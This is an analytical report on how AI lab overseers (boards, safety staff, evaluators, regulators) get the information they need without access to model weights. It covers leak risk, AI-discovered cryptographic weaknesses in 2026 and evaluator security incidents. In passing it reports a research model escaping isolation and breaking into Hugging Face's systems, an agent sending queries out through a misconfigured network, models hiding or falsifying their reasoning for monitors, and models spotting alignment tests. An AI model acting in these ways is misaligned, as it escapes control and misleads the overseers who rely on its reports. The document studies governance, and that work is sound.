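# What AI lab overseers need to know, and whether they need access to the models

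## The overseers of an AI lab and the assets it protects

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The companies therefore guard the weights closely, along with the code, data and research methods behind them. They also expect overseers, including directors, safety staff, outside evaluators and regulators, to judge whether the models are safe. Many of these overseers never handle the guarded assets. They work from metadata, meaning facts about the models and the company's conduct, such as test results, computing power used, deployment dates, approvals and incident records.

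If overseers learn too little from metadata, they may approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one. But giving them copies of the weights creates more places from which the weights can be stolen.

### Who the overseers are and what they can stop

Directors have the broadest power and usually little contact with the models. They appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the law gives them some right to see company records. OpenAI's board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving the board. Companies differ in who chooses their directors. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director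 of OpenAI's commercial arm. At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders' votes control the other three seats.

Some boards assign safety oversight to a committee. The OpenAI Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee, and a memorandum with California's attorney general sets out its authority. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets all of the company's own thresholds.

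Internal safety staff test models, build safeguards and watch for misbehaviour, but their formal role is mostly advisory. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the leadership approves or rejects them. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on release, according to Stokel-Walker. It is less clear who makes that decision at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, did not recall any explicit requirement in the company's prospectus to defer to the board.

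Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company follows its own rules, and they normally answer to the board instead of the managers whose work they examine. They cannot stop a release, but they can report a finding to someone who can. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, assigns similar work to legal and compliance staff, who review whether risk management follows the framework.

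Outside evaluators have no veto either. Their influence depends on what they find and whom they may tell. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a post of 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations whose staff will examine the company's safety work from inside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a larger role in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their auditors would use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims, then give the full report to the board and executives and a summarised or redacted version to the public. They write that most outside assessments now rely on public information and public products, and that companies that grant more access do so through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

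Regulators can impose duties and penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act require companies to document how they manage severe risks and to report certain incidents. Governments can also influence companies without a formal order. In June 2026, OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before the public because the Trump administration had asked it to, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026).

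### The decisions

Five decisions recur: whether to start or continue a training run, whether to let staff use a model, whether to release it, whether to pause, and how to respond when something goes wrong. The first three follow the life of a model, and OpenAI now ties them to a sequence of reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides that life into three stages. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

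| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside isolated computer systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, on their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | The public and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Classifiers are programs that recognise dangerous requests or actions and block them.

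OpenAI describes the move from research to staff use as a large change in risk, though it gets less public attention than a release. The model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before allowing that, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. It also tests how easily people and software can monitor the model, because a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to supervise than one that cheats silently.

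Releasing a model opens it to users who may want to cause harm, so OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results in a system card. For its most capable models, outside organisations also run tests, and OpenAI reviews the warnings its monitors raised during staff use. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at any stage, and the board's safety committee oversees the process.

Overseers have only recently had to make decisions about training itself. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability during development needs safeguards at once, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further, arguing for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error,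 with rewards for success.) In the long term, OpenAI aims to produce safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though it concedes that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard.

OpenAI made the reverse decision, to pause, twice in 2026. In July, one of its models escaped isolation during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, citing that incident and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the announcement, added that the company's largest planned run remained on hold.

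The second pause began with a smaller incident. On 20 September an AI agent in training, working on a search task, used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central stopping system, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, not counting the time people need to understand an alert and decide.

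Responding to an incident also means deciding whom to tell. Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Where the law requires a report, the company must gather the facts and send them to the authorities before a deadline.

### What the companies guard

The weights matter most because anyone who has them can run the model. A thief can use it without the company's monitoring, and can train it further to stop refusing dangerous requests. The loss is also permanent. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) points out that once people can download a model, copies can spread worldwide and nobody can take them back.

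Code is the software that trains, tests and serves the models. Stolen code saves a competitor a good deal of engineering and may show an attacker where the defences are weak, but a thief also needs the weights to have the finished model. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods of designing and training models that give a company its lead. They are harder to protect than a file because a researcher can pass one on in conversation. A rival who learns one can use it in every later model.

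Training data includes text, worked examples and practice tasks a company has collected, bought or made. A thief gets this data without paying what the company paid, and may also get private material. Chains of thought are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Safety staff read them for signs of bad intent. A competitor could train its own model to imitate them. Kembery and colleagues also warn that publishing them might make a model easier to jailbreak, or prompt into ignoring its safeguards.

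To protect these assets, companies practise compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee access only to what the job requires. A spy then has fewer people to bribe or deceive, a hacker has fewer accounts to take over, and unusual activity is easier to notice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how OpenAI restricts access to unreleased models. OpenAI encrypts the weights, requires more than one person to approve access to them, and keeps detailed logs. Only authorised staff may use the interfaces to a model's parameters, and the company limits how fast anyone can extract data through them. It also screens employees and monitors them for unusual behaviour.

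A company can give overseers access to a model without giving them a copy. Kembery and colleagues distinguish which part of a model someone can reach, what that person may do with it, and which group the person belongs to. Discussions of oversight often refer to black-box and white-box access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs, as a customer does. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the weights or the model's internal computations. A company can offer either kind on its own premises or through a controlled connection.

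### How restriction can leave overseers uninformed

A permission list that keeps out spies also keeps out safety researchers who aren't on it. Those researchers hear about a new model from the team that built it. Directors are even further from the model, because the team reports to managers, who write the directors' briefing, and someone at each step chooses what to pass on. Directors can therefore end up with little information even if no one hides anything.

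OpenAI's embedded assessors work under such limits. Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported narrower access when the programme began in November. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. Von Arx objected that outsiders rely on employees to tell them what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Its head of frontier assurances said that the assessors get deep access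 to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The least information is available about models that a company has not released. OpenAI publishes a system card when it launches a model, so it can use a model internally before any such document describes it. The risk assessments in the *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to OpenAI's externally deployed models, and to internal ones only "in some cases". Yet the main actor in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

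*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) appeared on the news site Axios on 24 November 2026. It cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

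Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If they are right, the gap in understanding exists within the companies as well as between the companies and the public. But the employees are anonymous, and their impressions of executives don't show what information a board received. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The public saw the unreleased models' power mostly through their effects, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the Hugging Face break-in.

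### The separation claim

One response to this tension is that it is largely avoidable, because overseers need information and thieves want assets, and a company can separate the two. Set out as an argument, this separation claim has four premises:

1. Each oversight decision turns on a limited set of facts.
2. People with access can report those facts without handing over the assets.
3. Overseers can rely on the reports.
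4. The reports are much less dangerous to hold than the assets.

Therefore overseers do not need the assets.

Suppose a board committee must decide whether to release a model that may be good at hacking. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is in the highest cyber tier if, among other things, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The first premise of the separation claim is that the committee needs only a few facts: whether the model reached that tier, how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out, which safeguards are in place, and whether they held under attack. The second premise is that the testers can report these facts without including weights, code or a working attack.

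Under the third premise, the committee's reliance on the report might rest on an auditor's check, penalties for false statements, or two teams independently reaching the same result, rather than on trust alone. The fourth premise compares a stolen report with a stolen model. The report may embarrass the company or give an attacker useful information, but the thief cannot run it. The first three premises show that an overseer loses nothing essential by staying away from the assets, and the fourth explains why a company would want the overseer to stay away.

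Someone has to run the model to produce results to report, but according to the separation claim, that person need not be the overseer. For a director, this is close to the usual division of labour in a large company, where board members read reports about operations and seldom carry them out. An outside evaluator would have to give up much more, because running the model on tests they choose is a large part of their job.

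## When a fact matters to a decision and when it is dangerous to hold

The first premise of the separation claim is that each decision depends on a limited set of facts, and the fourth is that reports are much less dangerous to hold than the assets. Both premises are about amounts: how much a fact matters to a decision, and how much damage leaking it would do.

### What a report is worth to a board

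Decision theorists measure what a fact is worth by its value of information, meaning how much better someone can expect to do by learning the fact before deciding. "Better" means a lower expected loss, which is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. As a formula:

*value of information = expected loss of deciding now − expected loss of deciding after the report*

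By this measure a report is worth nothing if none of its possible results would change the decision.

Suppose a board must either release a new model or withhold it, and there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous (all numbers here are invented). Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100. Withholding a safe one causes a loss of 5, which includes lost revenue and whatever good the model would have done. The other two outcomes cause no loss. Without a report, the expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10 from releasing and 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 from withholding, so the board withholds. A perfect report would reduce the expected loss from 4.5 to zero, so no report can be worth more than 4.5.

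The board could do better with the result of a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, so the test flags 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones. The board withholds every flagged model, for a loss of 90 × 5 = 450. It releases the other 830, of which 20 are dangerous, because the loss from releasing them is 2,000 and the loss from withholding them would be 4,050. The total loss is 2,450, or 2.45 per model, compared with 4.50 without the test. The test is therefore worth 2.05 per model.

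A test that catches only 50% of dangerous models lets 50 of them through, along with 810 safe ones. Releasing all of these would mean a loss of 5,000 and withholding them a loss of 4,050, so the board withholds models whether they pass or fail. Its loss stays at 4.5, so the test is worth nothing. A pass is still informative, because it lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 5.8%, but with these losses the board will release a model only if that chance is below about 4.8%.

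Hands-on testing, in which evaluators run the model on tests they choose themselves, might catch 95% of dangerous models with the same rate of false alarms. Only five dangerous models in the thousand then get through, and the expected loss falls to 0.95. (There is evidence that deeper access improves detection, though nothing as exact as these figures.)

| What the board has | Dangerous models that pass, per 1,000 | Decision after a pass | Expected loss | Value of the report |
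|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | – | Withhold | 4.5 | – |
| Test that catches 50% | 50 | Withhold | 4.5 | 0 |
| Test that catches 80% | 20 | Release | 2.45 | 2.05 |
| Hands-on testing that catches 95% | 5 | Release | 0.95 | 3.55 |

The example partly supports the first premise. The board needs only the facts that could move the chance of danger across 4.8%, and most of what the company's engineers know could not do that. But learning that the model passed is worth 0, 2.05 or 3.55 depending on the test, and the board can't tell which unless it also learns how hard the testers tried. The limited set of facts it needs therefore has to include facts about the testing.

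Which facts are decisive also depends on the stakes, so no single list works for every model. If releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, even the 95% test becomes worthless. The board would lose 5,000 from the five dangerous models that passed, but only 4,050 by withholding every model that passed. Real boards can also release a model to selected customers or ask for stronger safeguards, and a test too weak to justify release may still show which safeguards to add. The zeros in the table are partly a result of the example allowing only two choices.

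### What a leak would cost

A fact's sensitivity is the probability that it leaks multiplied by the harm the leak would do, with a reduction for harm that someone can undo:

*sensitivity = probability of a leak × harm × share of the harm that nobody can undo*

A stolen password scores low on the last term if its owner notices quickly and changes it, but stolen weights score the maximum because the developer can't take back the thief's copy. Information can also become less sensitive over time. A planned release date is no longer secret once the release happens, and a software flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once most users have installed the fix.

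The formula does not specify whose harm counts. If an incident record leaked, the company might lose customers, but the public might learn something it had good reason to want to know. A company that counts its own embarrassment as harm will consider many facts too sensitive for overseers, so the harm that matters most here is harm to people outside the company, along with losses that a rival could exploit.

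In the board example, we can weigh value against sensitivity. Suppose hands-on testing means putting a copy of the weights on an evaluator's computers, and a leak of the weights would cause a loss of 1,000, none of it reversible. We assume this is ten times the loss from releasing a dangerous model because a company can withdraw a model it serves from its own computers but not one that somebody has stolen. Going from the 80% test to the 95% test lowers the expected loss by 2.45 − 0.95 = 1.5, so the change is worthwhile only if it adds less than 1.5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.15 percentage points (roughly one chance in 670), to the chance of a leak.

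Some of these inputs are much harder to know than others. A company can estimate the cost of a delay from its sales forecasts, and testers can measure false alarms on models that have proved harmless in long use. The share of dangerous models that a test catches is harder to establish, because a dangerous model that passes looks just like a safe one until it does damage. The initial 10% is a judgement. The added chance of a leak is probably the hardest to know. Learning from experience whether an arrangement raises the risk by 0.15 points would require watching thousands of similar arrangements, and only a handful of organisations do this work.

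The answer is also sensitive to the inputs. If the chance of danger is 2% instead of 10%, the better test is worth only 0.3 more than the weaker one, and the tolerable increase in leak risk shrinks to 0.03 percentage points. If the chance of danger stays at 10% but the loss from a leak is 100 instead of 1,000, the tolerable increase grows to 1.5 points. Two people may therefore disagree about giving an evaluator the weights only because they disagree about how well the evaluator secures its computers.

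Relevance and sensitivity are separate scales, and knowing where a fact stands on one does not fix its place on the other. For a board deciding whether to release a model, examples of all four combinations are easy to find:

| | Little harm if it leaks | Serious harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Could change the decision** | Whether the model failed a required hacking test | A method of breaking an encryption scheme in current use |
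| **Would not change the decision** | Test results for an older, public model | An unpublished trick that makes training cheaper |

The separation claim fits the two examples in the left-hand column. It also fits the training trick, since the board loses nothing by never seeing it. Relevance depends on the decision, though, and the trick might matter a good deal to a regulator trying to predict how capable next year's models will be. The claim runs into trouble in the top right-hand corner, where facts both matter to the decision and are dangerous to hold. Dangerous abilities tend to put facts there because they raise both the stakes of the decision and the harm from a leak. The fourth premise is therefore least reliable when a model's abilities are most dangerous. For example, a company can publish the finding that its model is no help to someone making a pathogen, but if the model is a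 great deal of help, few people should hold the evidence.

### Reports that are themselves sensitive

The most convincing evidence that a model could help build a biological weapon is a transcript of it doing so, with an expert's notes on which steps would have worked, but that transcript would also give readers part of the instructions. Testers can safely circulate a score instead, but readers can't tell from a score whether the questions were hard or whether the answers would work in a laboratory. Evidence of cyber capability raises the same problem, at least until the makers of the affected software have fixed the flaws it reveals. For example, the outside report on the Hugging Face break-in was published with redactions.

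Chains of thought are sensitive for a commercial reason, since rivals could train their own models on them. METR (2026), the evaluation organisation, has published a simplified version of the scheme by which it sorts the company data it holds:

| Category, from least to most sensitive | Examples |
|---|---|
| Published | Evaluation results and transcripts that anyone can read |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results for public models; API keys to those models |
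| Sensitive model access | Outputs of private models; hidden chains of thought; API keys to either |
| Highly sensitive information | Model architectures, training processes, release dates, internal incidents |

(An API key is a code that lets a program use a model, much as a password lets a person into an account.)

The bottom row poses a problem for the fourth premise. Release dates and incident records are standard examples of metadata, yet METR guards them more closely than the keys to an unreleased model. This is partly reasonable, because a company can cancel a stolen key in minutes but can't undo the leak of a release date to a rival. However, the ranking leaves out the weights themselves, and it probably reflects what METR's partner companies want kept secret as well as what would harm the public. It shows that some metadata is more sensitive than some kinds of access to a model,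 but not that metadata is as dangerous as weights.

Compute figures are a milder case. An overseer may want to know how much computing power a training run is using, since larger runs tend to produce more capable models. A competitor with the same figures could estimate how big the next model will be and roughly when it will be ready. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see compute allocation. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

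Facts that are harmless alone can also reveal a secret when combined. METR warns its staff about the names of calendar events, which appear on displays outside meeting rooms, and about betting on public forecasting sites where they may have inside knowledge. It also warns them not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, because this "reveals information by exclusion". If an evaluator says it is not testing one company's model but declines to comment on another's, the listener learns something about the second company. A file of individually harmless facts may therefore need more protection than any one of them.

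### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Cryptography protects data with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in some of these problems, and the companies decided how much of each finding to share based on what it might endanger.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures. The other worked on AES, a widely used cipher, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could show outsiders what its model could do at little risk.

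The company took more care in November with a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards. Cryptographers designed those standards to withstand quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption. On 16 November Anthropic gave its results to several outside experts in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Two weeks later, as Anthropic published the work, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack fell far short of threatening the standards. The attack needs far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations, vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already impractical.

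When an AI found a much faster quantum attack on the mathematics behind the new standards, decision-makers most needed to know how severe it was, and no one with only a summary could work that out. A director who read only that such an attack had been found might reasonably have taken it for an emergency. The reassuring fact was how much computation the attack would need against real systems, and the experts needed the algorithm to estimate that. With help from AI models, they improved the attack and then made the estimate.

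Another set of findings stayed secret. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them, and they would not publish their methods. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026).

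In this case, the secret is the finding that overseers have to weigh. Someone who stole the written method could use it without the model that produced it, if they had the skill and computing power. A full report of the finding is therefore itself a sensitive asset, and the fourth premise does not hold for it.

The first premise is stronger, because different decisions require different parts of the secret. A bank deciding whether to replace its encryption needs to know that some current schemes are weaker than people thought and that the post-quantum standards do not share the weakness. The companies disclosed both facts. The bank doesn't need to know the method, since it should switch either way, though more detail about severity might change how fast it moves. A director deciding whether to release the model needs to know how much human help and computing power the discovery took, and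 whether safeguards would stop a customer from repeating it. The director doesn't need the mathematics either, but attackers would have good reason to steal a memo that listed the computing power alongside the name of a cipher.

The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, did need the details to decide whether this research should continue. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the administration since the summer. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times reported that the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to *NSA Asked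 OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). That account relies on unnamed sources.

To judge whether a pause is worthwhile, someone has to estimate how close the method is to a working attack and how soon another country might find it independently. Both estimates require studying the method. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. The bank and the director can manage with a few facts because an organisation that holds the secret has assessed it for them.

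#### Checking a finding without spreading it

The number of people who must see a finding before others can trust it depends on the kind of attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post about the July attacks, draws this distinction. The attack on the weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so Anthropic can release the code for anyone to confirm that it recovers secret keys. The AES result only speeds up an attack that remains impractical, so nobody can check it by running it. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem it proves is the one that matters.

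A company can also prove that it has a complete break without revealing how the attack works. A checker can create a new key, hand over only the public part and ask the company to recover the private part. No such test exists for a faster attack that still needs too much computation to run, so its checkers have to read the mathematics, and each of them then knows the secret.

For the restricted findings, the public has had to rely on people who had been briefed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, told the Financial Times that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use and posed no immediate threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. These statements are stronger evidence than the companies' word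 alone, since the centre has its own experts and a reputation to lose. But those experts may have accepted the NSA's account of the mathematics without checking it themselves.

The companies will not publish their "exact discovery timelines", and they give no reason. A timeline might help a rival estimate how capable a model has to be to find such flaws, and how long the search takes. But the companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", and an outsider would need the dates to check that claim.

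#### The price of saying little

On 2 December, the NSA said in one notice that the discoveries were a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, but in another, issued with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). CyberScoop reported that people online speculated that the encryption behind banking had days or weeks left. The price of Bitcoin, whose signatures depend on one of the older kinds of mathematics, plunged. By Saturday, a US official was assuring the public that nobody needed to hoard food, in an interview for *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

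Experts without inside knowledge could do little more than reason from general principles. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, the cryptographer Schneier (2026) regretted having none and pointed out that a publishable result is very different from one that breaks real traffic. Schneier thought the new lattice schemes were easier targets than older ones such as RSA, which protects websites and email. This view was sensible and fit the lattice results that Anthropic published the same day, but it would not have led anyone to the restricted findings, which do not affect the post-quantum standards.

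Some information also got out despite the secrecy. When cryptographers set up CIRG in late November, Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break. Schneier still inferred from the list of members that they expected results about public-key cryptography, the branch that lets strangers communicate securely. The companies later ruled out weaknesses in the post-quantum standards, and sources told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the common form of RSA, according to Faisal. Each reassurance was useful to the public, but together they also narrowed the search for anyone hoping to find the weaknesses independently.

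There is a good argument that the secret will not last. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within a few laboratories or one country. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the joint statement supports the argument because two companies found the weaknesses separately. If others will find them too, a leak takes away only the head start that defenders would otherwise have had. The secret is then very sensitive while people are still replacing their encryption, and much less so afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedules. Much of the rest of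 the internet will probably take longer.

As a compromise between publishing and silence, CIRG has asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. A record of determined attacks that failed would be very useful to anyone choosing an encryption scheme. But a complete list of the systems that resisted would also reveal, by omission, the ones that did not.

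### Every extra holder adds risk

If each of *n* people who hold a secret has a chance *q* of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance each, the total risk is about 5% for five holders, 18% for twenty and 63% for a hundred. In the board example, where the tolerable increase was 0.15 percentage points, three evaluators who each added 0.05 points would use all of it.

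The formula is crude. It ignores that colleagues share computers, so one break-in can expose what all of them hold, and that one careless organisation may carry more risk than ten careful ones. It also treats a leak as all or nothing, when people who would never pass on a method may still hint that one exists. VandeHei reports that the cryptographic secret was kept for months, although at least two companies and two government bodies knew of it. But by late November there were rumours about both companies' work. These came from vague social media posts by employees and from researchers who claimed to have seen findings, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*.

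The obvious response to a dangerous fact is to let fewer people know it. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that any such work was to stay "need-to-know". OpenAI declined to comment. A rule like this lowers the risk of a leak, but it also leaves fewer colleagues able to notice a mistake or object to a decision.

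Sharing sensitive information with outside evaluators increases the number of people who hold it, and evaluators have been attacked. METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In March, one of its researchers, who had no access to sensitive data, was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A flaw in the application, which an AI had largely written, silently turned off the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key. Over three weeks, the attacker ran public models with the key, using up about $600,000 in free credits from the developer. METR was slow to notice because its own experiments use models heavily and produce many odd errors, and because the key had no spending limit.

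In May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to be after money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way of querying one of its databases. The database should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones. The attackers probed this opening in passing and apparently never found the bug that would have let them in. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it to METR for a reward.

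METR believes that nobody stole sensitive information in either incident, and it calls both near-misses. The March attacker took only the kind of thing an owner can cancel. The May incident is more worrying for the fourth premise, because METR had a sensible scheme for separating sensitive data and somebody still put data in the wrong place. METR has since hired a head of security, moved its public applications onto separate infrastructure and begun to monitor for unusual use of its keys. Two incidents are too few to estimate a leak rate, but they make it hard to treat an evaluator's added risk as zero.

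METR's confidentiality rules are meant to limit how much any one leak could expose. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know about it. They refer to it by a code name such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Nobody else at METR can generate or read its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in live mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips.

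These precautions make oversight harder, because an evaluator's colleagues cannot check work they are not allowed to see. Under the rules, staff should also base any comment about a company on public information alone. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official communications they should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a certain ability, since a listener might take that as inside knowledge. During a week of rumours like the one in early December, the best-informed independent experts would have been less free than the others to correct the rumours.

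## What boards can judge from dates, approvals, compute and incident records

The separation claim is most convincing when an overseer is checking what a company did. Reporting whether a safety committee approved a launch, for example, doesn't reveal how the model works. The second premise, that people with access can report the relevant facts without handing over the assets, should therefore hold best for the records that boards normally see.

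*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of audit. Model-level audits test what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. System-level audits examine the controls around it, such as access permissions, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits cover who may approve a release, whom staff must tell about a problem, and whether anyone can override the decision. Gomez and colleagues think model-level audits give the strongest direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance-level audits stay valid for longer because lines of authority change slowly. A board can do much of a governance-level audit from metadata alone, but a company can follow its own procedure and still release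 a dangerous model.

### Four kinds of record

Evaluation results mostly inform decisions about staff use and release. A score measures how a model did on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. It can't show what the model would do with better tools or more attempts, and even an accurate score is easy to misread. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automatic tests check each fix. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed. A director who took the score as a measure of useful work would overestimate the model.

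Errors that make a model look better behaved than it is are more worrying. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour may behave better than usual, and the board would then receive a clean result that doesn't reflect how the model behaves outside the test.

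A company can also mislead its directors through its choice of measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress. Three showed acceleration when reasoning models arrived, but the fourth, built from a coding test called WeirdML V2, did not. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under those conditions. A company that showed its board only the WeirdML measure would be reporting accurately, but the board could wrongly conclude that progress had not sped up. The problem may get worse, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Evaluation results are the one kind of record here for which access to the model would clearly help, because an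 overseer could run a different test.

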